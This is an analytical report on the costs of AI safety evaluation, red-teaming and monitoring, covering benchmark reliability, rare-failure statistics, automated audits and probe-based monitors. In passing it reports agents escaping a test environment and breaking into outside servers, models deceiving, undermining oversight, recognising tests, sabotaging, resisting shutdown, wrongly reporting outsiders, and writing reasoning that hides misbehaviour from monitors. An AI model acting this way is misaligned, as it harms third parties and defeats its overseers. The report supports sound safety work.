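where *n* is the number of tasks and *m* the number of scaffolds. *M* measures real differences between models, *A* how much the ranking changes from task to task, *B* how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and *E* the remaining noise. More tasks do nothing to reduce *B/m*.

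Suppose that *M* is 1, *A* is 2, *B* is 1 and *E* is 3.3. Running 50 tasks with one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.47, and even infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Running 25 tasks with each of two scaffolds also takes 50 runs per model, but gives a reliability of 0.61. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.1.

Hardy and colleagues also project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and that careful allocation could cut costs by up to 83%. These savings apply to ranking models by general ability, so an evaluator who needs to know how well a model can hack gains little from adding customer-service tasks.

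Sharing logs avoids paying for the same runs twice. Hugging Face argues that reusing the most expensive results just once would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. The EvalEval Coalition has published a common format for this purpose. But a log can't show how a model would have done with a better scaffold or a higher limit, and an auditor who relies on a lab's logs has to trust that the lab ran the test properly. Publication can also spoil a benchmark. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, HAL's agents found the answers online instead of working them out.

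Evaluators could also save money by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. The reverse is easy. *Beyond Success Rate* calculates what finished runs would have scored under a lower limit, so one set of long runs gives a curve of scores at different limits. The result may not be exact, because an agent that is told its limit can pace itself. Adamczewski and Bloom raise this problem about their own correction, since their software had shown Astra about $140 remaining when it had already spent its $300 limit.

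Extending the curve upwards is much harder. A short run on a task that needs 50 million tokens fails, just as it would on an impossible task. AISI lists the problem as an open question and is developing methods to forecast results at high budgets. Until those methods work, a forecast from short runs could miss the abilities that are most important for a safety test to find.

Estimating a whole accuracy curve with confidence also adds to the cost of an evaluation. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) considers a system that samples several answers and keeps the one a checker scores highest. With a simple design, measuring accuracy at 64 sample sizes to within about three points, with 95% confidence, takes 192,000 answers on a test of only 100 questions. Most of those answers are needed because of uncertainty about which questions might have been on the test. An evaluator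 who only wants results for those 100 questions can skip them, but can't then claim that the results hold for similar questions.

### Rerunning a suite after two years

Suppose a team builds a suite of 100 tasks and runs a model five times on each. Every run uses 10 million tokens at an average of $2 per million after caching discounts, so running the model costs 100 × 5 × 10 × $2, or $10,000. Grading costs $2 per run and infrastructure $1. The staff spend two weeks on the work at $5,000 a week. One expert attempts each task, taking five hours on average at $120 an hour, so the expert attempts cost $60,000.

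Two years later, the team reruns the suite on the same model, perhaps to check that its software still gives the same results. The model's price has fallen by 7% a year, the average in Zhu's matched-model index. The cost of grading has fallen by a factor of 4.7 a year, the rate for older capabilities. The rerun takes one week of staff time.

The team then tests a new model at the same price per token and raises the limit tenfold, to 100 million tokens. Not every run reaches the limit. Without feedback, about 6% of McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath runs used up their tokens, compared with 34% on TerminalBench. In this example, 60% of runs still stop at 10 million tokens and 40% use all 100 million, so the average is 46 million. Grading and infrastructure costs per run grow in proportion.

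| | First evaluation | Same model, two years later | New model, ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | $10,000 | $8,700 | $46,000 |
| Grading | $1,000 | $50 | $200 |
| Infrastructure | $500 | $500 | $2,300 |
| Staff | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Human baselines | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $81,500 | $14,250 | $58,500 |

Rerunning the test on the old model is cheaper mainly because the team already has the baselines and software. If the provider has retired the model, the team can't repeat the test and has to rely on its old logs.

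The bill for the new model could be much higher. If every run used the full 100 million tokens, running the model alone would cost $100,000. Rerunning the old model at the new limit for comparison would add about $40,000 if its runs followed the same pattern. If the new model solved nearly every task, the team would need harder ones, and paying experts to attempt each of 20 week-long tasks once would cost $96,000.

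The first evaluation cost $21,500, excluding the human baselines. A planner who divided that by 13 for each of the two years would have budgeted about $130.

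## What it costs to find rare failures by red-teaming

An evaluator can estimate the cost of running a benchmark in advance because the number of tasks is fixed. The cost of finding a failure by red-teaming depends on how rare the failure is, and it may turn up on the first attempt, on the millionth, or never. A red-teamer who finds nothing has to decide how many attempts are enough.

### The rule of three

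If a model has probability *p* of failing in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. A tester who sees no failure in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Putting an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on a failure rate takes 300,000 trials with no failures. These trials cost $3,000 at one cent each, a plausible price for a short question and answer, and $1.5 million at $5 each, which is closer to the price of an agent's run.

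| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $0.01 each | Cost at $5 each | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $1,500 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $150,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $1.5 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $15 billion | 1 |

Testing for a failure that is ten times rarer costs ten times as much. If one failure turns up, the tester needs about 474,000 trials to support the claim that 300,000 trials without a failure would have supported. By contrast, about 1,000 independent questions are enough to estimate an ordinary exam score near 50% to within three percentage points.

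### Cheaper trials and growing use

If the price of a trial falls tenfold, the same $3,000 buys 3 million trials, enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in a million. But if use also grows tenfold, from one billion to ten billion requests a day, a rate of 1 in a million still allows 10,000 failures a day. These daily volumes are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models handle billions of requests a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands.

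If an organisation will tolerate *F* failures a day among *U* daily uses, the rate it has to rule out is *F/U*. At a price of *c* per trial, the cost is

*3 × c × U / F*

The cost falls only if *c* falls faster than *U* grows. If use grows fivefold a year and trials get 13 times cheaper each year, a $3,000 test costs about $440 after two years. With the same growth in use, if trials get only 7% cheaper each year, as is typical for a model already on sale, the test costs about $65,000. The second case is closer to what a red-teamer faces, because the trials run on the model being tested. Each new model also needs its own trials.

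The number of trials is less daunting for a lab than for an outside evaluator. Ruling out *F* failures a day takes 3/*F* days' worth of the model's normal traffic, whatever the volume. For 10,000 failures a day, that is as many trials as the model handles in 26 seconds, and for one a day, it is three days' worth. A lab's revenue grows with its traffic, so the cost of testing can remain a steady share of income. As traffic grows, an institute on a fixed grant has to accept a looser bound each year or find more money.

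### When a clean trial proves less

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and automated tests often aren't. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 automated audits on each of several versions of GPT-4.1, with 100 scenarios for each of 15 kinds of failure. It warns that scores cluster by kind of failure, so error bars that treat the audits as independent are unreliable. If results within each kind had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,500 audits would carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. If no audit found a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be roughly 2% instead of 0.2%.

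The trials also have to resemble real use. Red-teamers deliberately write unusually difficult requests, so the model may fail far more often on those than on customers' requests. If one customer request in 1,000 resembles the red-teamers' requests, and the model fails on 1% of those and never on the rest, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A team could estimate this rate with a few hundred well-chosen trials, but it would need to know how common such requests are and be right that the model never fails on the others.

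Grading mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a model grades 300,000 transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Someone then has to read those 300 transcripts. At ten minutes each and $120 an hour, that costs $6,000, twice as much as running the trials at one cent each. If the grader also misses a fifth of real failures, the tester needs 375,000 clean trials for the same bound.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

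Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures without running hundreds of thousands of trials. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, and two requests that the model refused may have very different probabilities. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

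The method extrapolates from those few requests. It converts each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores in the sample:

*log(1/n) = aψ + b*

Here *ψ* is the score that one request in *n* exceeds. The line gives the expected score of the riskiest request in a much larger set. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it will shrink by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

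In the main tests, older Claude models were given requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 requests came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 requests in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Having fewer underestimates is an advantage in safety work, where an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate.

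Whether this saves money depends on access to the model. Most of the tests read the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes one pass per request. An outside evaluator who can't see those probabilities has to sample many answers to each request. At 100 answers per request, a forecast from 900 requests uses 90,000 answers, as many as sending 90,000 requests once each. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling fewer answers by stopping early on requests that look safe.

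They also tested whether forecasts could help a red-teamer with a fixed budget choose between a cheap model and an expensive one to write the test requests. The expensive model cost 10 to 100 times as much per request. Forecasts from small samples picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed more than a hundredfold in the risk they uncovered.

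Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold, but real traffic can be millions of times larger than a test set. They also assumed that future requests come from the same mix as the test requests. That assumption is probably wrong for people trying to misuse a model, because they change their approach when it fails.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a different shortcut, called importance sampling, to estimate the risk from a given request. The method samples answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original fails once in 100,000 answers and the altered version once in ten. A sample of 1,000 altered answers contains about 100 failures. If each was on average 10,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 1 in 100,000. Getting 100 failures from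 the original would take about 10 million answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so it suits labs testing their own models and anyone testing open ones. The estimate can be wrong if the altered version rarely produces the failures the original is prone to.

### The price of an automated audit

Red-teaming a model in a conversation or as an agent takes more than one question. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the work. A researcher describes a scenario in a short seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any software tools the subject model calls, the subject model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software.

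Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes running the full set of more than 170 seeds, with up to 30 turns each, as "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend", and gives no figure in dollars. A rough estimate assumes that the auditor, subject model and judge all cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, like Claude Opus 5.5, and that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. It also assumes that each of 30 turns adds 1,000 tokens, half from the auditor and half from the subject model, and that the judge reads the transcript once and writes 5,000 tokens. The auditor and subject model would then cost about 59 cents each and the judge 22 cents, or $1.40 per seed. The full set would cost about $240, or several times that if the models reasoned at length.

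One published figure suggests this is the right order of magnitude. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check benchmark tasks for errors, for about $0.60 per task on average. Those checks didn't require running a subject model, so a behavioural audit of similar length should cost more.

The choice of tool also affects the cost. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that Petri used 717,000 tokens on average, while a rival tool, SimpleAudit, used 422,000. Petri's auditor used 3.2 times as many tokens as SimpleAudit's, but SimpleAudit used 1.9 times as many as Petri on the subject model. A team testing an expensive model with a cheap auditor might therefore pay less with Petri, even though it uses more tokens in total.

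At $1.40 each, 300,000 audits would cost about $420,000. The auditor and the judge are supporting models, so their cost could fall faster than the subject model's. But Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises using the strongest available model as judge and says a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. The table shows how much the cost depends on whether a team follows that advice.

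| Assumption | Cost of 300,000 audits after two years |
|---|---|
| All three models fall in price by 7% a year | $365,000 |
| Subject model falls by 7% a year, auditor and judge 4.7-fold | $165,000 |
| Everything falls 13-fold a year | $2,500 |

### What Petri and Bloom have found

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models as auditors. The 555 transcripts per subject model included cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with misuse. Some models also reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when the scenario made clear that it was harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. These results show that a behaviour can occur, but Anthropic cautions that the scores are rarely useful as absolute rates because they depend on the choice of seeds.

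Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used Bloom, a companion tool that measures how often a known behaviour occurs, to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. They needed only a few days to design and generate the tests. Each test had 100 conversations and ran three times. If none of the 300 conversations showed the behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on its rate, which is far too loose for a product with millions of users.

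Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models that they had instructed to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary versions. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. The best judge model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on 40 transcripts, though the team had refined the judging instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

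Whether a failure appears at all can depend on which model is the auditor. On one of the odd behaviours, GPT-5 found a gap of about one point between the altered and ordinary models, while other auditors found gaps of about six. A clean result from a weak auditor may therefore be poor evidence about the subject model, even if it covers many conversations.

Subject models can also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which makes failures look rarer than they are. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that rewriting the seeds by hand and adding a model to filter out unrealistic messages cut the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47%. Buying more trials doesn't correct the bias that remains.

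### What still needs people

Models now do much of the routine labour. They write variations on a scenario, play the users, simulate the tools and do the first round of scoring. Anthropic used Petri to recreate one experiment in about 15 minutes, after the original had taken more than an afternoon to build. At $120 an hour, 15 minutes of work costs $30, compared with $480 for four hours.

People still supply most of the ideas. In October 2025, Anthropic said models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch, and in January 2026 its researchers were still brainstorming and revising seeds. Stronger models may have taken over some of this since. Anthropic's staff also collected real instructions, tools and code by hand so that auditors could build more convincing settings. Specialists are hard to replace where a judge model can't tell whether an answer is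 correct. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom for such questions, and it may take a chemist to judge whether dangerous-looking laboratory instructions would work.

Anthropic's accounts of Petri and Bloom measure this human work in hours and days and don't give rates of pay, so any total cost is an estimate. If the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors spent three 40-hour weeks on it, the time would cost $14,400 at $120 an hour. Paying people to run enough trials for a statistical bound makes little sense, because at 20 attempts an hour, 300,000 attempts would take 15,000 hours and cost $1.8 million at the same rate. People are worth paying to find new kinds of failure, which models can then test thousands of times.

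Some organisations offer bounties, which pay outsiders only for failures they find. This limits the organiser's cost but makes it hard to interpret a bounty that turns up no failures. Suppose 50 specialists each spend 40 hours on a bounty and find nothing. The organiser pays no rewards for work worth $240,000 at the same hourly rate. But unless it has recorded their attempts, it can't tell whether people searched and found nothing or nobody searched.

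## What it costs to monitor models in use

Red-teamers can stop after a set number of trials, but the cost of monitoring depends on how much people use the model. The daily bill is

*M = V × (f × c + a × w)*

where *V* is the number of exchanges (a request and its response), *f* the share that the monitor checks and *c* the cost of a check. The share of exchanges that reaches a human reviewer is *a*, and each review costs *w*.

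Monitoring overhead is the cost of monitoring a model as a share of the cost of serving it. Developers usually publish a figure that covers computing but not reviewers' wages. If a day's traffic costs $100,000 to serve and $10,000 to monitor, the overhead is 10%. If both prices then fall tenfold, the costs drop to $10,000 and $1,000, and the overhead is still 10%. If use also grows tenfold, the monitoring bill returns to $10,000. As long as the overhead stays constant, a lab's monitoring bill rises and falls with its total spending on serving the model, whatever happens to the price of a token.

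The overhead, as a percentage, can also fall without saving any money. A monitor that costs a tenth of a cent per exchange adds 10% when the exchange itself costs one cent and 2% when it costs five.

### Second readers, filters and probes

The simplest monitor is a second model that reads every exchange. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this could double the cost of serving if the second model is about as capable as the first. A cascade costs less because a small filter reads every exchange and passes only the doubtful ones to a larger model.

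A probe is cheaper still. It is a small classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as harmful and harmless. Its inputs are the watched model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally as it processes text. These are already computed, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on Google's open Gemma 3 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

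The table compares these designs for a million exchanges, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The monitored model is priced like Claude Opus 5.5, so serving the exchanges costs $18,000. In each check, the monitor reads all 2,500 tokens and writes a 50-token verdict. The large monitor is also priced like Opus 5.5, and the small one like Claude Haiku 5.5. The filters and probes forward 5% of exchanges.

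| Design | Monitoring cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Large model reads everything | $11,000 | 61% |
| Small model reads everything | $275 | 1.5% |
| Small model reads everything, large model reads 5% | $825 | 4.6% |
| Probe on everything, large model reads 5% | $550 | 3.1% |
| Probe on everything, small model reads 5% | $14 | 0.08% |

The large model's overhead is below 100% because a monitor mostly reads, and input tokens cost less than output tokens. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would raise the overhead to 117%.

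In the cascade of a small and a large model, the large model processes 5% of the traffic but accounts for two-thirds of the bill. Even if the small model became free, the bill would fall by only a third. A planner who assumed the whole cascade's cost would fall as fast as the small model's would budget far too little.

Cheap monitors may also miss more. Kramár and colleagues tested probes and Gemini models on requests for help with hacking. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade, in which the probe passed doubtful prompts to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. At one such setting, the probe passed on about 8% of prompts. If those prompts were of average length, the cascade would have cost about a twelfth as much as Flash, so either they were shorter or the two figures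 come from different settings. With agents, a cascade could instead cost more than the share of cases passed on suggests, because the doubtful cases may be the longest.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so every new model needs a new probe. In Google DeepMind's experiments, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, but a simple probe trained only on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in long ones. Better probe designs closed most of that gap without training on long prompts. A customer who uses a model through its provider's interface can't see the activations and has to pay for a second model to do the monitoring.

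### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic built its first constitutional classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The classifiers are named after the constitution, a set of written rules that Anthropic used to generate training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another on its output, both built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to less than 5%, and computing costs rose by an estimated 23.7%. The estimate is based on token costs for a sample of real queries and assumes efficient caching.

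Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then compared four systems. The table gives their costs relative to a version of the original design.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per million attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small filter, then a larger classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 |

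Red-teamers found only one weakness in the cheapest system, the fewest of any system. With a count that small, its lead over the next two systems could be due to chance.

Newer models and better engineering cut the cost of the single classifier to a third before Anthropic added a filter. The filter cost a third as much as the larger classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, so an average exchange cost 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43, of a full check. The filter accounted for 77% of that. The final system replaced the filter with an almost free probe and passed on only 5.5% of traffic, which cut the average cost to about 0.055 of a full check. This matches the eightfold saving over the filter system that the paper reports.

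Most of this saving can't be repeated. A probe that already costs almost nothing can't get much cheaper, so further savings have to come from passing on fewer exchanges or from cheaper classifiers. The 43-fold fall in cost came from a change of design rather than a decline in price, so it shouldn't be extrapolated as a yearly trend.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The earlier 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost much less to use, so the two overheads aren't directly comparable and the relative costs in the table are a better guide. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. An overhead of 1% on that spending is $24 million, and an overhead of 23.7% is about $570 million.

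### OpenAI's monitoring of agents with tools

OpenAI reports a much higher overhead for a different task, monitoring its own agents for unauthorised actions. In July 2026, agents in an internal hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations.

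OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the monitoring covers every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. At Astra's release in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extended the monitoring to outside customers' use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost". In the formula, *f* is now 1 for these workloads, so OpenAI can no longer save money by monitoring only some of them.

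OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring, followed by a human response. Probes run first, then a model reviews the monitored agent's recent reasoning and actions, and then another agent investigates suspicious cases. For sensitive work, a fourth layer investigates further by comparing the transcript with network logs before anyone gets an alert.

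Two details help explain why OpenAI's overhead is so far above Anthropic's 1%. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, to catch anything they missed. In the worked example, adding such a sample to the design with a probe and a large model would raise the overhead from 3.1% to 6%. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also go directly to the reviewing model without being screened by the probes. OpenAI's August post doesn't break down the 20%, but in the example a large model would have to read about a third of all exchanges to reach that figure.

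The cost also depends on how often the monitor runs. For frontier training and Codex, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its history. For the 20-step agent described earlier, a monitor that reads the full 40,000-token history once, at $4 per million tokens, costs 16 cents. Rereading the history after every step costs $1.68, before any discount for cached text.

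In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone involved in OpenAI's system wrote that several monitors, including older models, check every agent's work. Another participant assumed that older models would be cheap to add, but someone pointed out in reply that GPT-5 and its successors were among the cheapest models per token that OpenAI had made.

### Costs that don't appear on the monitor's bill

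Checking a response before showing it makes the user wait. Sharma and colleagues avoided most of this delay by having the output classifier score the text as the model writes it and stop the response if the score gets too high. The delay is harder to avoid when checking an agent's actions. If an agent takes 200 actions and waits three seconds for approval of each, the task takes ten minutes longer. OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents originally worked after the fact, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

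False alarms can also interrupt expensive work. OpenAI expects its staff to pause a suspicious run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If a false alarm stops 10,000 chips for an hour at $2.74 per chip-hour, the idle chips cost $27,400.

For customers, a false alarm usually means a refused request. The first constitutional classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3.8 million a day on a billion exchanges. That estimate rests on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or 500,000 in a billion. Anthropic calls this an 87% improvement, but the version of the original design in the later comparison refused only 0.073%, which would make the improvement about a third. At 1.8 cents per exchange, 500,000 refusals would cost $9,000 a day in lost sales, compared with $14,000 for the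 cheapest design in the worked example on the same traffic. Losing customers altogether would cost more.

A developer may also have to choose a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI trained a family of models with up to a hundredfold difference in the computing used for initial training, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax, and also uses the term for the slight loss of ability when a developer picks the smaller model without using the extra computing.

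Suppose a large model answers a question with 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, and a smaller one needs 8,000 tokens at $2 per million. The answers cost 1 cent and 1.6 cents, so the tax for using the smaller model is 60%. A monitor that reads the reasoning must also process eight times as much text, and the user probably waits longer, a delay that OpenAI left out of its comparison. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding.

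The tax may become harder to avoid. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules. But Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability "has no good substitute now".

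If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, its developer has to pay for other evidence. For example, OpenAI tested asking the model follow-up questions about what it did and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies. This made misbehaviour easier to detect, especially in models that had reasoned only briefly. The developer pays for the follow-up only when someone wants a closer look.

### A million alerts a day

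Human review can cost more than all the computing. If a service handles one billion exchanges a day and its monitor flags 0.1% of them, reviewers receive one million alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, that is about 167,000 hours of work, or nearly 21,000 people on eight-hour shifts. At the $120 an hour used for earlier examples, the review costs $20 million a day, compared with $18 million to serve the traffic at 1.8 cents per exchange. Less specialised reviewers at $30 an hour would still cost $5 million a day.

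A rate of 0.1% is not especially high. On ordinary short prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised false alarms 0.3% of the time and the chosen probe 0.7%. Most alerts will be false if misuse is rare. For example, if one exchange in a million is harmful, the million alerts contain at most 1,000 real cases.

Developers therefore use models to investigate alerts before people see them. Suppose an investigating agent costs 50 cents per alert and dismisses 99% of them. The investigations cost $500,000 a day, and human review of the remaining 10,000 alerts costs $200,000. The total of $700,000 is about 4% of the cost of serving the traffic. The saving depends on the agent rarely dismissing a real case.

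OpenAI's internal figures suggest that low alert rates are possible. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own red-teaming. That is about seven alerts a day, and no more than about one per 10,000 sessions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's work on chain of thought, reports that false alarms haven't been a big bottleneck on internal Codex traffic. A public service may well have a higher alert rate because it has many more users, some of them hostile. Even at one in 10,000, a billion exchanges a day would produce 100,000 daily alerts.

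Better-behaved models would reduce the workload. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so some of that drop could be due to missed cases.

Part of the staffing cost doesn't depend on the number of alerts. OpenAI's top-priority alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who have to respond at any hour. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $1.05 million at $120 an hour, though keeping staff on call costs less.

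### Growth in use against falling prices

Published figures measure the growth of AI use only indirectly. In the Vercel data mentioned earlier, spending on tokens rose by 37% despite lower prices, so monitoring that costs a fixed share of that spending would also have cost 37% more. Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half of the year, which implies growth of roughly sevenfold a year, although its serving costs will have grown more slowly if margins widened. Across the industry, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year measured by arithmetic and 4.6-fold measured by the ability to run agents.

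If use grows by a factor of *g* each year and the cost of a check falls by a factor of *r*, the computing bill for monitoring is multiplied by *g/r* each year. The table shows what a $1 million bill becomes after two years, treating capacity as a rough stand-in for use.

| Yearly growth in use | Checks get 13 times cheaper a year | 4.7 times cheaper | 7% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,900 | $45,000 | $870,000 |
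| 2.6-fold | $40,000 | $310,000 | $5.9 million |
| 4.6-fold | $125,000 | $960,000 | $18 million |

The factor of 4.7 applies to capabilities that models have had for two years, so it suits a small classifier whose job stays the same. If agents' use grows as fast as the capacity to run them, that decline barely keeps the monitoring bill level. A lab that keeps its existing monitor at its existing price will have costs closer to those in the last column. If the monitor has to be as strong as each new model it watches, the cost per check may not fall at all.

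The cost of human review also grows with use. If use grows 4.6-fold a year, the $200,000 a day spent on reviewing alerts would rise to $4.2 million a day after two years. To keep the cost at $200,000 a day, the lab would have to cut the share of exchanges that reach a person from one in 100,000 to about one in 2 million.

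## Building a safety budget for several years

A planner can forecast the budget more accurately by splitting it into staff and outside experts, subject models, and supporting models, then projecting each part at its own rate. The argument for a shrinking budget relies on the assumption that all these costs fall at the same rate. Infrastructure costs belong with the part that uses the infrastructure. For example, the GPU an agent works on counts as a subject-model cost because longer runs need it for longer.

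### A rate for each part

Each part needs three numbers: its cost today (*b*), its annual decline factor (*r*), and its workload factor (*g*), which is next year's amount of work divided by this year's. If those factors stay constant, the budget after *t* years is

*B(t) = the sum, over all parts, of b × (g / r)ᵗ*

If a part's workload doubles each year while the price of the work falls fivefold, that part costs 40% as much after one year and 16% as much after two. Rising prices fit the same formula. If pay rises 5% a year, *r* for staff is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

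| Part | Decline factor | What makes the workload grow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and experts | Slightly below 1 | Harder tasks to write and judge |
| Subject models | About 1.07 for a model already on sale, with no clear trend from one new model to the next | More releases, longer tasks, higher token limits |
| Supporting models | About 4.7 for long-established work, but about 1 if the job always needs the newest model | More and longer transcripts, more customers to monitor |

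The published estimates that frontier costs rise at least threefold a year already include the effect of longer reasoning. A planner who uses them shouldn't also raise *g* because answers are getting longer, since that would count the same growth twice.

The workloads can also grow together. If a subject model's transcripts become three times as long each year, its graders have three times as much to read. The grading bill then falls by only 40% a year, instead of 80%, when the price of grading a given amount of text falls fivefold annually.

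### One programme, three forecasts

Suppose a programme costs $1 million a year: $400,000 for staff and experts, $400,000 for subject models, and $200,000 for supporting models. The table shows its annual cost after two years under three sets of assumptions, with staff costs flat in each.

| | Today | All model use gets 13 times cheaper a year | Subject-model costs triple each year, supporting-model costs fall fivefold | Prices stay flat, model workload doubles each year |
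|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and experts | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Subject models | $400,000 | $2,400 | $3,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Supporting models | $200,000 | $1,200 | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Total | $1 million | $0.40 million | $4.0 million | $2.8 million |

Even if every model got 13 times cheaper each year, the programme would cost about $400,000. That is 68 times the $5,900 that results from dividing the whole $1 million by 13 twice.

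The total depends most on how fast subject-model costs grow. If those costs stayed flat in the second forecast instead of tripling, the total would drop from $4.0 million to about $0.8 million. If supporting models got 13 times cheaper each year instead of five times, the total would drop by only $7,000. A planner should therefore put more effort into estimating how many runs the next models will need and how long they will be than into choosing between published estimates of how fast costs fall.

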